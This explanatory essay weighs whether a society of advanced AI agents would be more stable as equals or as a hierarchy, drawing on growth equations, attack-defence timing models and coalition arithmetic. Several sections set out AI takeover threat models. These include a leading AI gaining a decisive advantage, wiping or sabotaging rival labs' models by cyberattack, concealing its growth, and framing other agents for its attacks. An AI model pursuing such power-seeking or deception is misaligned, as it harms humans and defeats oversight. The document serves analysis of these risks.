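# Equal or ranked: which kind of society of advanced AI agents would be more stable?

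## The two arrangements and what "stable" means

A society of AI agents is a population of artificial systems that pursue goals, act on the world and deal with one another by trade, negotiation, threat or command. No society of superhuman agents exists yet. Researchers and philosophers argue about what one would look like because the answer bears on who could seize control of it and how humans would fare inside it. One dispute is whether the agents would be roughly equal in power or very unequal, and which of the two arrangements would last.

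In an egalitarian society, many agents have roughly equal power and none commands the others. An example is a thousand agents with about the same computing power, money and skill that trade, make agreements and quarrel. In a hierarchical society, agents differ clearly in scale or rank, and the larger can command, govern or contain the smaller. An example is five very large agents that each direct 199 small ones, set their tasks and can cut off their electricity if they disobey. Scale means how much computing power, capability and resources an agent has.

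Humans would rank near the bottom in both arrangements. Each of the thousand equals would be far stronger than any person, so "egalitarian" describes relations among the AI agents and implies nothing about how people would fare.

### Three things called hierarchy

Arguments about AI hierarchies often mix different meanings of "hierarchy". *Why we live in hierarchies* (Zafeiris and Vicsek, 2017), a survey covering groups from pigeon flocks to human organisations, distinguishes three. An order hierarchy ranks its members by some quantity, such as firms by number of employees or painters by the average price of their work, and the members need not interact. A flow hierarchy is a chain of command in which orders travel down, and requests and information travel up. In a nested hierarchy, larger units contain smaller ones, as organs contain tissues and tissues contain cells. Among AI agents, the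 three become unequal power, command, and nested agents, whose parts are themselves agents, as a firm consists of people.

An army combines command with containment, since officers give orders to soldiers and divisions consist of smaller units. But command, containment and differences in power can also occur separately. Two AI systems might differ a thousandfold in computing power without either taking orders from the other. The less capable party can also be in command, as when people today direct AI systems that outperform them on many tasks. A federation contains its members without commanding them if the members make the decisions. Formal theories of nested agents address when such a group counts as an agent in its own right.

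Rank also varies with the activity. Pigeons in the same flock follow one rank order when feeding and an entirely different one in flight. Likewise, one AI agent might lead another in cyberattack but trail it in manufacturing, and then which agent is more powerful would depend on the activity.

For chains of command there is a numerical measure, which Zafeiris and Vicsek describe under the name global reaching centrality (GRC). For each agent *i*, take the share C_i of all the other agents that its orders can reach, directly or through intermediaries. With N agents in all, and C_max the largest of these shares,

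GRC = Σ (C_max − C_i) / (N − 1).

A single commander directly above everyone else gives a score of 1. The thousand equals, who command nobody, score 0. The five large agents with 199 subordinates each score only about 0.2, because no agent's orders reach more than a fifth of the population. Adding one agent in command of the five raises the score to 0.999. By this measure, a world of five rival blocs is closer to the society of equals than to an empire, even though a small agent's position would be much the same in a bloc as in an empire. The score is therefore a good indicator of whether anyone rules the whole population, but a very poor one of how those at the bottom live.

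A group can have a dominant member in every pair and still score 0. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so each of the three can reach both of the others around the loop. Three AI agents whose strengths and weaknesses formed the same kind of loop could each subdue one of the others, and none would rank highest. Zafeiris and Vicsek leave open whether such a loop is a hierarchy.

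They treat command as the most important type, partly because a ranking or a set of nested groups can be redrawn as a network of arrows and measured in the same way. This makes the mathematics easier but can mislead readers about politics, because an arrow that means "larger than" looks the same as one that means "gives orders to". Whether the larger AI agents would give orders is one of the questions in dispute.

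### Stability and the three tests

In systems theory, stability has little to do with whether a system is good. *Stability*, a short dictionary entry from Principia Cybernetica Web, gives several definitions. One is the tendency of a system's parts to stay within recognisable limits despite disturbances, and another is the capacity to return to equilibrium after displacement. The equilibrium can be a state of rest or an endlessly repeated motion. A society of equals could therefore be stable even as every alliance within it formed and dissolved, provided its members stayed roughly equal.

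Scholars of international politics have often meant more by "stable" than long-lasting. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) defines a stable system of states as one that will probably keep its essential characteristics, with no nation dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. By this definition, a world dictatorship is unstable however long it lasts. For a single nation, the paper defines stability as a good prospect of staying independent without having to fight for survival.

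In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2005) suggests that one all-powerful authority might be "perpetually stable", using "stable" in the other sense. He and the political scientists could agree on every fact about such a world and still disagree about whether to call it stable. It is clearer to use "stability" only for an arrangement's tendency to persist or to recover after a shock, and to consider its merits separately.

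Three tests cover the most important merits in this debate. The first is whether an arrangement prevents domination, so that no agent can impose its will on all the others. The second is whether it protects weaker agents, including humans, from stronger ones. The third is whether it maintains pluralism, so that many different values survive.

More variety is not always better on the third test. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that a wide spread of values among those who hold power allows moral trade, in which parties with different values strike bargains, and plausibly improves reflection, but also makes conflict and failures of coordination more likely. Considering only these effects, the essay estimates that the best number of powerholders is roughly ten thousand to a million, if they differ from one another about as much as randomly chosen living humans do. A thousand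 equal AI agents would fall short of that range by a factor of ten, and by much more if many were near-copies of one model. Five large agents would be even further below it. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, but it shows that a society can have no dominant agent and still have little variety in values.

The tests most clearly give different results for a singleton, which is a single agent, or a fully united group, that controls everything important. Bostrom originally defined it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would all qualify. Bostrom thinks that good enough surveillance and security technology could let a singleton stop every internal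 challenge and so last forever. If it enforced one creed forever, it would be as stable as possible but would fail the pluralism test.

A singleton might also do well on pluralism. Bostrom says it need not be monolithic. It could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine at the top might only guarantee security, almost unnoticed. Such a world could protect its weaker members and let many values flourish. It would still fail the test of domination if the machine alone held ultimate power, because everyone's freedom would depend on its continued restraint. Bostrom also counts as a singleton a world where all advanced cultures have come to hold the same fundamental values, which would have lost that variety even if nobody dominated anyone else.

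In a draft on how many superintelligences to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values are in line with humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a ten per cent chance that humanity's ruler will be aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned. They tentatively judge the second outcome safer.

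The reasoning assumes that the chances are independent. If developers train all the AIs by similar methods, the AIs may all turn out well or all turn out badly, and having many of them would then give little protection. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves add the risk that humans become a "civilian casualty" of long, fruitless wars between AIs. A society of a thousand equal AIs could keep any one of them from ruling and preserve a wide range of values among them without protecting anyone weaker than they are.

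### From one AI to many

Until recently, most writing about advanced AI assumed that one system would end up in charge. The assumption drew on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds the next. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) sets out the reasoning. A general AI might modify its own processes and add hardware more easily than any human ever could, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave at least one agent of enormous scale. For there to be only one, the leader must also gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to defeat all rivals together, before the others catch up. Whether a small lead could grow that large depends on the systems' rates of improvement.

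The assumption still shapes everyday practice. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, observe that developers concentrate on building a single, maximally powerful model, that benchmarks score models one at a time, and that most alignment researchers imagine humanity facing one superintelligent system. They would prefer diverse teams of agents, which they say search more widely and settle less quickly on a wrong answer. Their argument is about scientific discovery and leaves open who would hold power within a team.

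The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the two visions "AI monotheism", in which one AI controls everything, and "AI polytheism", in which large numbers of different AIs, of varying but roughly equivalent power, coexist in some sort of equilibrium or at least for a long period. He describes polytheism as a sliding scale from an "AI-oligopoly" to a "fully diluted" world. An oligopoly has a small number of competing AIs, few enough to analyze each one's moves with game theory. A fully diluted world has an almost unlimited number, so the suitable tools are those that economics and evolutionary biology apply to large populations.

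This division mainly describes how many AIs hold power and leaves open how they rank. The thousand equals and the five giants with their subordinates are both polytheistic. The five giants alone form an oligopoly, but they and the other 995 together form a steep hierarchy.

Beren also notes that opinion has tended to follow the state of the industry. The monotheistic view prevailed in the field's earliest days and again when OpenAI was years ahead of its competitors, while polytheism has gained support now that several laboratories are close together. But he points out that monotheism also predicts a close race, since one would expect a race if the winner stood to take everything. The close competition in 2026 is therefore weak evidence for the polytheistic view.

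Beren (2026) draws a distinction that helps clarify what a decisive advantage requires. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the transcript of a talk he gave in December 2025, he says there is a wide gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody". The strongest of a thousand agents might beat any other one-on-one and still lose to a coalition, a set of agents that act together while remaining separate. Much of the disagreement about AI societies concerns what happens when one agent is stronger than any other but not stronger than all the others combined.

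Stability also depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. If a little spending is enough, one hostile agent can do immense damage, or even take over, despite being surrounded by well-behaved agents. If the attacker must spend far more, the majority can contain it, much as human societies contain their criminals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use an example from computer security to explain how the balance can shift with the amounts spent. Suppose a program has a hundred equally hard-to-find flaws, and attacker and defender each have the means to find one. The defender will have repaired the flaw that the attacker found only one time in a hundred. A defender with enough money to find and repair nearly all the flaws is usually safe.

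Opinion about where all this leads falls into four main camps, though some people belong to more than one.

- **A balance of power.** Naam, in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, expects safety to come from wide access to many AIs, whose distributed capabilities check one another.
- **A singleton.** Bostrom thinks one more likely than not, partly because human organisation has already grown from bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies.
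- **A secure top.** Others want a governing authority whether or not one is likely, because independent powers may be unable to stop arms races or a ruinous scramble for space; in one version a few superintelligences govern, and everyone else lives as their tenant, free to do whatever does not threaten security.
- **Nested cooperation.** In his talk Beren imagines AI minds joining into larger "super-minds", somewhat as single cells once joined into animals, around values that the members can accept.

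The first and third camps fear different things. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay sympathetic to a balance of power, lists the dangers on each side. With many independent powers, the risks are the spread of dangerous weapons, repeated takeover attempts and failures to cooperate. With a single centre, they are the permanent entrenchment of one set of values, ruthless competition for the top position and a single point of failure. The essay adds that rival states might strike first if they believed one project was about to take control. It treats the two futures as ends of a spectrum; between them, a few governments could each run their own AI project.

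### How agents are organised in late 2026

Small versions of both arrangements already exist among language-model agents. Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026, is close to the flat one. Only AI agents can take part, though humans may watch. Jang reports in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* that over a million agents were registered within days, and that they were soon debating philosophy, trading technical skills and drafting a constitution for themselves. The Virtual Lab at Stanford, which *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites as an early "research fleet", has a chain of command in which one agent coordinates several others that use specialised tools to study proteins.

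People set up the agents on Moltbook and in the Virtual Lab and own the computers they run on, so every agent has a human above it who can switch it off. For stability, this is the most important difference between these two examples and a society of superhuman agents.

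## How a small lead grows among equals

Equality among AI agents could end without an attack or a broken agreement. An agent may be able to use what it has to get more, for example by spending its earnings on computing power or by improving its own software. A small difference between two agents may then widen or shrink, depending on how quickly large agents grow compared with small ones.

### Three kinds of growth

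The simplest model of this process has one equation. If x is an agent's scale and t is time, then

dx/dt = k·x^p.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the agent adds scale. The constant k sets the overall speed, and p sets the returns to size. An agent twice as large as another adds twice as much scale each month when p is 1, less than twice as much when p is below 1, and more than twice as much when p is above 1.

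Suppose that two agents follow this equation with the same k and p. One starts 10 per cent ahead, and the smaller one at first grows by 1 per cent a month. After 90 months they would have these sizes:

| p | Follower | Leader | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 2.71 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

The pattern follows from each agent's percentage growth rate, which is k·x^(p−1). With p below 1, this rate falls as an agent grows, so the follower grows faster than the leader and the ratio between them shrinks towards 1. With p equal to 1, both agents grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays at 1.10, although the absolute gap widens from 0.10 to 0.25. With p above 1, the larger agent has the higher rate, so the ratio grows. In the last row of the table, the leader's size becomes infinite less than a month later.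 No real agent can become infinitely large, so the equation must fail at some physical limit, and the important question is how far ahead the leader is by then.

Whether a constant ratio is safe depends on how resources affect the chance of winning a fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that economists who study conflict calculate that chance from either the ratio of the two sides' resources or the difference between them. At p = 1, the follower is in no more danger after 90 months than at the start if the ratio is what matters, but it is in more danger every month if the difference is. In the second case, the follower would not be safe even at p = 0.5, because the absolute gap in that row also grows, from 0.10 to 0.14.

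People usually describe a lead in AI as a length of time. If the follower reaches every level L months after the leader, and both double in size every d months, then with p = 1 the leader is always 2^(L/d) times as large as the follower. A three-month lead makes the leader 8 times as large if the doubling time is one month, but about 1.19 times as large if it is twelve months. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources, the leader would win 89 per cent of the time in the first case and 54 per cent in the second.

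### Could one agent outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives a reason to expect p to exceed 1. Today an economy can spend its output on machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. Once AI and robots can do every kind of work, it can also spend its output on labour, which produces more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much. If AI does accelerate growth this way, a leading country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output without threatening anyone.

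Trade complicates this because countries that trade extensively grow together, so the bloc with the largest combined economy grows fastest. A leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow a bloc of all the other countries, and the United States has only about a quarter.

With p above 1, a society could become unequal even if everyone starts exactly equal. Davidson imagines a hundred people who each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Fear of the second split might deter people from the first, but Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could remove that fear.

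Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy the most convincing. The leader has to make each discovery, whereas its rivals can buy the product, take it apart, steal the design or train their own AI on the leader's outputs. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A company could do this more easily because it is better coordinated, and a single AI agent might be better coordinated still. Copying could also become harder once AI systems do the research, since few human employees would know enough to leak anything important.

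The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. By Davidson's estimate, a company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up would have to double its capital every month to exceed that total, which would give it $512 trillion. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI matches human abilities, and at that rate the company would end with only about $1.7 trillion. He later added that the relevant AI would already have improved its own software far beyond that point, so faster doubling was more plausible than he had first thought.

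A temporary lead in technology could also become a permanent lead in resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is still unclaimed. If a leader claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was far ahead, its rivals could later match its technology and still have far fewer resources.

### What a decisive advantage would take

Beren Millidge combines several of the conditions for a decisive advantage into one rule: during recursive self-improvement, the time the leader takes to double its capability must be much shorter than its lead over the nearest rival. This restates the formula 2^(L/d) in words. The rule also requires that returns do not diminish, because with p below 1 each cycle adds proportionally less than the one before.

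Early writers expected each cycle of self-improvement to take seconds or hours, because they imagined an AI thinking at the clock speed of a processor. Today's language models produce at most a few thousand words or word fragments per second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. At that pace, a three-month lead amounts to at most one cycle. Hardware also limits the pace, because new chips and power supplies take months or years to arrive, however good the software is.

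Beren finds the evidence on returns mixed but leaning towards p below 1. Developers have to double their training resources for each further fixed reduction in a model's prediction error. Algorithms have improved at a steady rate while the number of people working on them has grown rapidly. But computer chips improved exponentially for decades without, as far as he knows, an exponential rise in investment over the whole period. The evidence from training is also limited because nobody knows how much practical power a fixed reduction in prediction error gives.

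The leader must then turn intelligence into control. Beren thinks the fastest way would be a cyberattack that deletes rival laboratories' models or plants subtle faults in them. Gaining control through elections or markets would probably be too slow if rivals were only months behind. He weakly doubts that the leader would gain a decisive advantage, and thinks that with a narrow lead it would still face rivals able to combine against it.

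Progress during 2026 has weakened one part of this judgement. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research, so the human part of each cycle is getting shorter, but the rest of the cycle may not. If a six-month cycle is half research and half training, making the research ten times faster cuts the cycle to 3.3 months, and even instant research would leave three months of training. The share of work that AI does also doesn't measure p.

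When every laboratory speeds up equally, a follower that stays three months behind falls further behind in capability. If the doubling time falls from twelve months to three, the leader goes from 1.19 times as capable as the follower to twice as capable. Millidge's doubts about returns and hardware still stand, but his argument from slow cycles is weaker than it was.

### Attack, defence and delay

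In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the contest using only lengths of time. Their basic model has two AIs, and three parameters decide the outcome:

- **Lag time (LT)** is how long after the first AI the second begins its development.
- **Attack time (AT)** is how long a fully developed AI needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- **Defence time (DT)** is how long it needs to plan and put in place a defence.

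Both AIs also need the same period of development before they can do either. The first is ready to strike after that period plus AT. The second is protected after LT, plus the same period, plus DT. The shared period cancels out, so the first AI wins if

AT < LT + DT.

The leader wins if defending takes longer than attacking, however small its lead. It also wins if the lag is longer than the attack, however quick the defence.

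Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate the chance of a single victor under different assumptions. Someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes half as long might put it at 92 per cent or more. With an average lag of 60 time units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the chance is close to 100 per cent. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, it falls to about 0.3 per cent. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts, because nobody has measured any of the three quantities for superhuman AI.

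The timing model and the growth equation can give very different results for the same lead. With a doubling time of twelve months, a three-month lead makes the leader only 19 per cent larger. In the timing model, that lead is fatal to the follower if an attack takes less than three months. The results differ because the timing model assumes that an attack always disables an undefended AI and never harms a defended one, whatever their relative strength. Bostrom has argued that the leader's chances also depend on whether development speeds up near the end, because a fixed lead in time then becomes a larger lead in ability. This makes no difference in the timing model, but it matters if relative strength affects the outcome of a fight, as it usually does.

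In later versions the AIs choose whether to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that each AI maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A potential attacker then compares the value of winning (V), of attacking and failing (F) and of not attacking (N). It attacks if its chance of success exceeds

(N − F) / (V − F).

If an AI values winning at 100, peace at 20 and failure at 10, a chance of success just over 11 per cent is enough to make trying worthwhile. If retaliation or lost trade lowers the value of failure to −100, the AI needs a chance of more than 60 per cent. If failure is no worse than peace, any chance of success is enough.

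Two further changes favour peace. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend, because a rival might strike while it is preparing its own attack. And an AI with many rivals has to defeat all of them. If it had a 90 per cent chance against each of ten rivals, and the chances were independent, it would beat all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Against 999 rivals its chance would be practically zero. But the chances might not be independent if the rivals were near-copies of one model, since they might all share the flaw that let the attacker in.

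Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' capabilities and about who is ahead. This advice is unusual, since political scientists often find that rivals who know each other's strength can avoid war by bargaining. The two philosophers reach a different conclusion because their models leave bargaining out. They defend the omission by arguing that a leader could accept concessions and then attack anyway, though they grant that large gains from trade might lead it to honor a bargain. The models also have only one round, so a follower that survives the first attack is safe for good. They don't cover conflict between AIs and people, for which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think ordinary models of war are more suitable.

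### Capture without greed

An agent can also gain power by changing the conditions under which everyone competes. In December 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued that large actors gain more than in proportion to their size because they can change their surroundings. Suppose, for example, that lobbying for a change in the law costs a fixed sum and the change raises every firm's profits by 1 per cent. A firm with a hundred times the profits of another gains a hundred times as much from the same expense, so it may pay for a change that the small firm could never afford, and it will choose changes that suit it.

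An agent that reshapes its surroundings can push p above 1 in the growth equation. If it uses a fixed fraction of its resources for this, and each unit used raises the return on everything it owns by the same amount, the extra growth is proportional to x². That term is negligible for a small agent but outweighs ordinary growth once the agent is large enough.

One thought experiment from 2026 imagines a society of equally brilliant artificial minds, none of them greedy or malicious, that share a limited supply of computing power and learn from one another's differences. One gets slightly ahead and uses its position to acquire more. The leader can foresee that the society will eventually suffer, but it can also see that the others will be harmed first, so it has no reason to stop. Its intelligence only helps it see this more clearly. The leader might control only the few questions that affect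 it and allow complete freedom on the rest, so a society that had lost its equality could still appear to have many different values.

The argument has no formal model behind it and depends mainly on two premises. The first is that being ahead helps an agent get further ahead, but with p below 1 the lead would shrink on its own. The second is that the agents have neither malice nor concern for each other, and want only to survive and improve. An agent that cared about the others would take harm to them into account even if it wasn't affected itself. The thought experiment therefore makes a good case that intelligence and the absence of greed are not enough, but a weak case that good will would fail.

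Its second claim is that limiting one resource makes agents compete over another. If the society capped computing power, agents would compete over data, better algorithms, physical machines or influence on whoever writes the rules. This is plausible, but a cap can still work even then. Suppose an agent's growth is proportional to its computing power to the power 0.6, multiplied by its data to the power 0.6. If both rise in line with its size, p is 1.2 and the ratio of the leader's size to its rivals' grows. Once computing power reaches the cap, only data can grow, so p falls to 0.6 and that ratio shrinks. The cap would achieve little if data could fully replace computing power, and it would stop growth altogether if neither were any use without more of the other.

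Davidson offers some evidence that important resources do not easily replace one another. He expects advanced AI to depend on factories, raw materials and human workers around the world, so even a country with a big lead in AI would see most new manufacturing happen abroad. But he also mentions a case in which competition shifted from chips to training methods. While the United States restricts exports of AI chips, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

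Influence over the rules is the exception, because an agent that has it can raise the cap. In the thought experiment, the agents limit the top position before anyone knows who will hold it, when each has reason to fear being ruled by another. An agent that already expects to win has much less reason to agree to the limit.

### Unequal networks of language models

Two experiments from 2026 show groups of language-model agents becoming unequal without anyone appointing a leader. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) studied whom agents choose to work with. Each network started with four unconnected agents, two each of two types, and grew for 100 steps. The agents had to answer questions or debate, and each held only part of the evidence. One agent would write a paragraph asking another to collaborate.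 The other decided whether to accept and how much text, how many rounds of discussion and how much reasoning effort to allow.

Stronger models usually became more influential, as GPT-4.1 did when it worked alongside GPT-4.1-mini. But an agent's instructions could matter more than its ability. Agents told to explain answers gained more influence than agents told to verify them when all of them ran on the same model, and generally even when the verifiers ran on a stronger one, Gemini-3.5-Flash. When the central agents were unreliable, false claims spread through the network, and weakening the explainers' links to the verifiers made answers modestly more truthful. The same change made answers worse when the central agents were reliable.

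The experiment gives only limited support to the idea that leads grow by themselves. The program that offered the agents partners chose each type roughly in proportion to its past share of communication, so part of the advantage of being prominent was built in. The agents also saw the name of the model behind each request, so some may have favoured a stronger model for its reputation. The leading type also did not take over completely. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that, under their assumptions, each type's share settles at a single stable level. A type that gets ahead early by luck would therefore lose that advantage in the long run, and the remaining inequality would come from lasting differences in models, roles and the agents' responses to them.

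In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied authority in a simulated village of 18 agents. They ran each version five times, for 30 rounds each. In every round the agents formed communities, discussed who should do what, chose their own work and shared the products. There were no votes, and nobody could enforce a decision. An agent had high authority if the others' final choices of work closely matched what it had proposed to them.

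Authority stayed unequal throughout. The best predictor of an agent's authority was how often it made proposals, with a standardised coefficient of 0.82 when all groups had the same skills and 0.78 when their skills differed. Accumulated wealth and the complexity of an agent's speeches had no reliable effect. This suggests that an agent can gain influence by setting the agenda without first acquiring resources. But the authority measure exaggerates the connection, because an agent that proposed nothing to others automatically scored zero.

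The villagers did not start as equals, since twelve belonged to two family clans of six and the other six had no family. Ji and colleagues also gave every agent extra modules for emotion, ethical judgement and social identity. Without these modules, average authority fell by 70 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 and by 39 per cent with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, so much of the effect came from the design of the agents. Agents could become leaders, but a successful agent could not compound its wealth by reinvesting a surplus, because each community pooled its goods and shared them out according to its members' preferences.

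## How weaker agents combine against a stronger one

An agent that is stronger than each of its rivals may still be weaker than several of them together. This is the main argument for expecting a society of equals to last. An agent that tries to rule has to defeat all the others, and they all have a reason to stop it. The argument works only if enough agents act together while their combined power still exceeds the leader's. It doesn't require them to be kind, and it can hold even if leads tend to grow.

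Beren Millidge explains the argument with an analogy from strategy games such as *Civilization*. In these games, more land supports more cities, more cities produce more research and soldiers, and soldiers conquer more land. Someone playing against the computer usually gets so far ahead that the outcome is no longer in doubt. When several people play under the same rules, they expand into empty land, fight a few wars that settle who holds what, and then ally against whoever is strongest or most aggressive, because people, unlike computer players, can foresee where a growing lead will end. After many rounds of diplomacy, Millidge says, the alliances tend to harden into two blocs of almost equal strength that stay at war indefinitely.

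Millidge expects weaker AIs to ally against the leader, as players do in games, if several AIs emerge from a close race. If returns to size diminish at some point, the leader's growth levels off, and the balance could then last indefinitely and survive random shocks. He assumes that the agents are clever and want power relative to one another. He grants that games exaggerate the effect, because players communicate instantly and mostly play to win, while historical empires had slow communications and other aims. In his reading of history, empires mostly failed to hold themselves together until around the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when rival coalitions became the main obstacle to world conquest.

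AI agents would communicate at least as fast as the players do. It is less clear that they would care mainly about relative power, and Millidge suggests that they might escape the stalemate by agreeing to divide the universe's resources in proportion to their strength. If they did behave like the players, they would form two hostile blocs rather than remain a thousand independent equals. The blocs would keep anyone from ruling everything, but humans would live between them during a permanent war.

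### How many agents must join

Suppose that a leader of power 3 faces nine agents of power 1, and that the powers of allies simply add. Four of the nine must join to outweigh the leader. If each decides independently and joins with probability q, the chance that at least four do so is

Σ C(9, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(9−k), summed from k = 4 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of nine. The chance falls steeply if the leader grows while the others stay the same size:

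| Leader's power | Agents that must join | Chance if q = 0.5 | Chance if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 75% | 27% |
| 5 | 6 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 9 | 0.2% | 0.002% |

In the first row, the nine weaker agents together are three times as strong as the leader, but at q = 0.3 they usually fail to stop it. In the last row, they are still stronger together than the leader, but they can't stop it if even one of them abstains.

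If all nine agents are copies that decide alike, their chance of success is the chance that they join, which is 50 per cent or 30 per cent in every row. Against a leader of power 3, being copies lowers the chance of success from 75 to 50 per cent for willing agents and raises it slightly, from 27 to 30 per cent, for reluctant ones. Copies do much better against a leader of power 8, because they never fall one member short. In a society of near-copies, therefore, either every agent would resist a leader or none would.

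Allies can help a leader too. If four of the nine weaker agents side with the leader, the five of them have a combined power of 7 against the remaining five. So the coalition argument shows only that a leader of this size cannot rule alone. It could still rule with followers, perhaps by promising them a share of the gains.

The calculation changes if powers do not simply add. *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008), a mathematical model of how early human groups might have become equal, calculates a coalition's strength as the average strength of its members multiplied by the square of their number. This rule comes from the Lanchester–Osipov square law, a classical theory of warfare that gives numbers more weight than individual ability. Two agents of power 1 then have a joint strength of 4, which outweighs a leader of power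 3. With q = 0.3, the chance that at least two of the nine join is 80 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the four that simple addition requires. The square law suits battles in which a whole group can attack one opponent at once, but it suits a contest poorly if one side's technology makes the other's numbers irrelevant.

The same question arises when agents differ in rank. As an illustration, suppose that there is one agent at the top, that each lower level has b times as many agents as the level above, and that each of these agents is 1/r as powerful as one above it. The level k steps below the top then has b^k agents, each with 1/r^k of the top agent's power, so its total is (b/r)^k. If powers add, the levels below can match the top agent only if

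Σ (b/r)^k ≥ 1,

summed over all of those levels.

If each agent has three direct subordinates (b = 3) and is ten times as powerful as each of them (r = 10), the 39 subordinates in three lower levels together have 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027, or about 0.42, of the top agent's power. Adding more levels would never bring the total above 0.43. With b = 10 and r = 10, each level has as much power as the top agent, so the 1,110 subordinates in three levels have three times its power and can succeed even if many don't join. If r is more than twice b, the top agent is stronger than everyone below it combined, however many levels there are.

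This result also depends on the assumption that powers add. The 39 subordinates would have about 16 times the top agent's strength under the rule that Gavrilets and colleagues use. But few would expect 27 agents, each with a thousandth of a superintelligence's power, to match it through numbers. In a steep enough hierarchy, safety from the top agent would have to come from something other than a revolt.

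### What breaks the balance

Stopping a leader benefits the agents that stayed out as much as those that fought, so each would prefer to leave the fighting to others, which economists call free riding. In the example with nine agents, one agent's choice matters only if exactly three of the other eight join. If each of them joins half the time, the probability of this is 56/256, or 22 per cent. A self-interested agent would then join only if its gain from stopping the leader was more than about 4.6 times its loss from fighting. Larger societies have more potential allies, but each ally has less reason to act. With 999 agents and a leader of power 333, any one agent has less than a 3 per cent chance of being decisive, however willing the others are, so its gain must be at least 37 times its loss.

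Conditional agreements reduce free riding. If four of nine weaker agents agree to fight only if all four do, each knows that the plan fails without it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on programs that can read one another's code, which would let each agent check that its partners will keep their promises. Humans have no equally good way to check. The agents would still have to settle which four take the risk of fighting while the other five benefit without fighting. Copies that know they all reason alike might avoid free riding altogether, because none could expect the rest to fight if it did not.

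Agents must also notice the threat in time. A leader of power 3 that doubled every month, while the other nine stayed the same, would be stronger than all of them combined in about seven weeks. It would therefore have a motive to hide its growth, and each of the others might see only part of the evidence. Groups of current models often handle scattered evidence badly. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of the Claude model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time.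 A group could similarly overlook evidence of a rival's growth that only one member had.

A leader can also attack before a coalition forms and add the power of the agents it conquers to its own. If a leader of power 3 captures one of the nine weaker agents, it has power 4, and five of the remaining eight must join to stop it. With q = 0.5, their chance of stopping it falls from 75 per cent to 36 per cent. After a second capture, the chance is about 6 per cent. After a third, the leader has power 6 and only six agents remain, so they can equal it at best. The other agents should therefore defend the first victim even if they care nothing about it.

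An offence-defence balance that favours attackers makes all of this worse, partly because it helps weak agents as well as strong ones. If one unit of attack could overcome more than three units of defence, the leader could defeat all nine agents, but any one of the nine could also defeat the leader. Whoever struck first would have the advantage, so agents with no wish to rule might attack out of fear. Threats of retaliation would deter attacks only if some of the victims' allies survived and knew whom to blame. A leader that could make its attack look like another agent's might turn the coalition's members against one another.

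### How foragers restrain the strong

Humans have probably joined together to restrain would-be rulers for a very long time. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Boehm (1999) argues that nomadic hunter-gatherers are as inclined to dominate one another as other apes are, and that they stay equal because the weak constantly work together against the strong. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group as a whole holds the position that the dominant male holds among chimpanzees.

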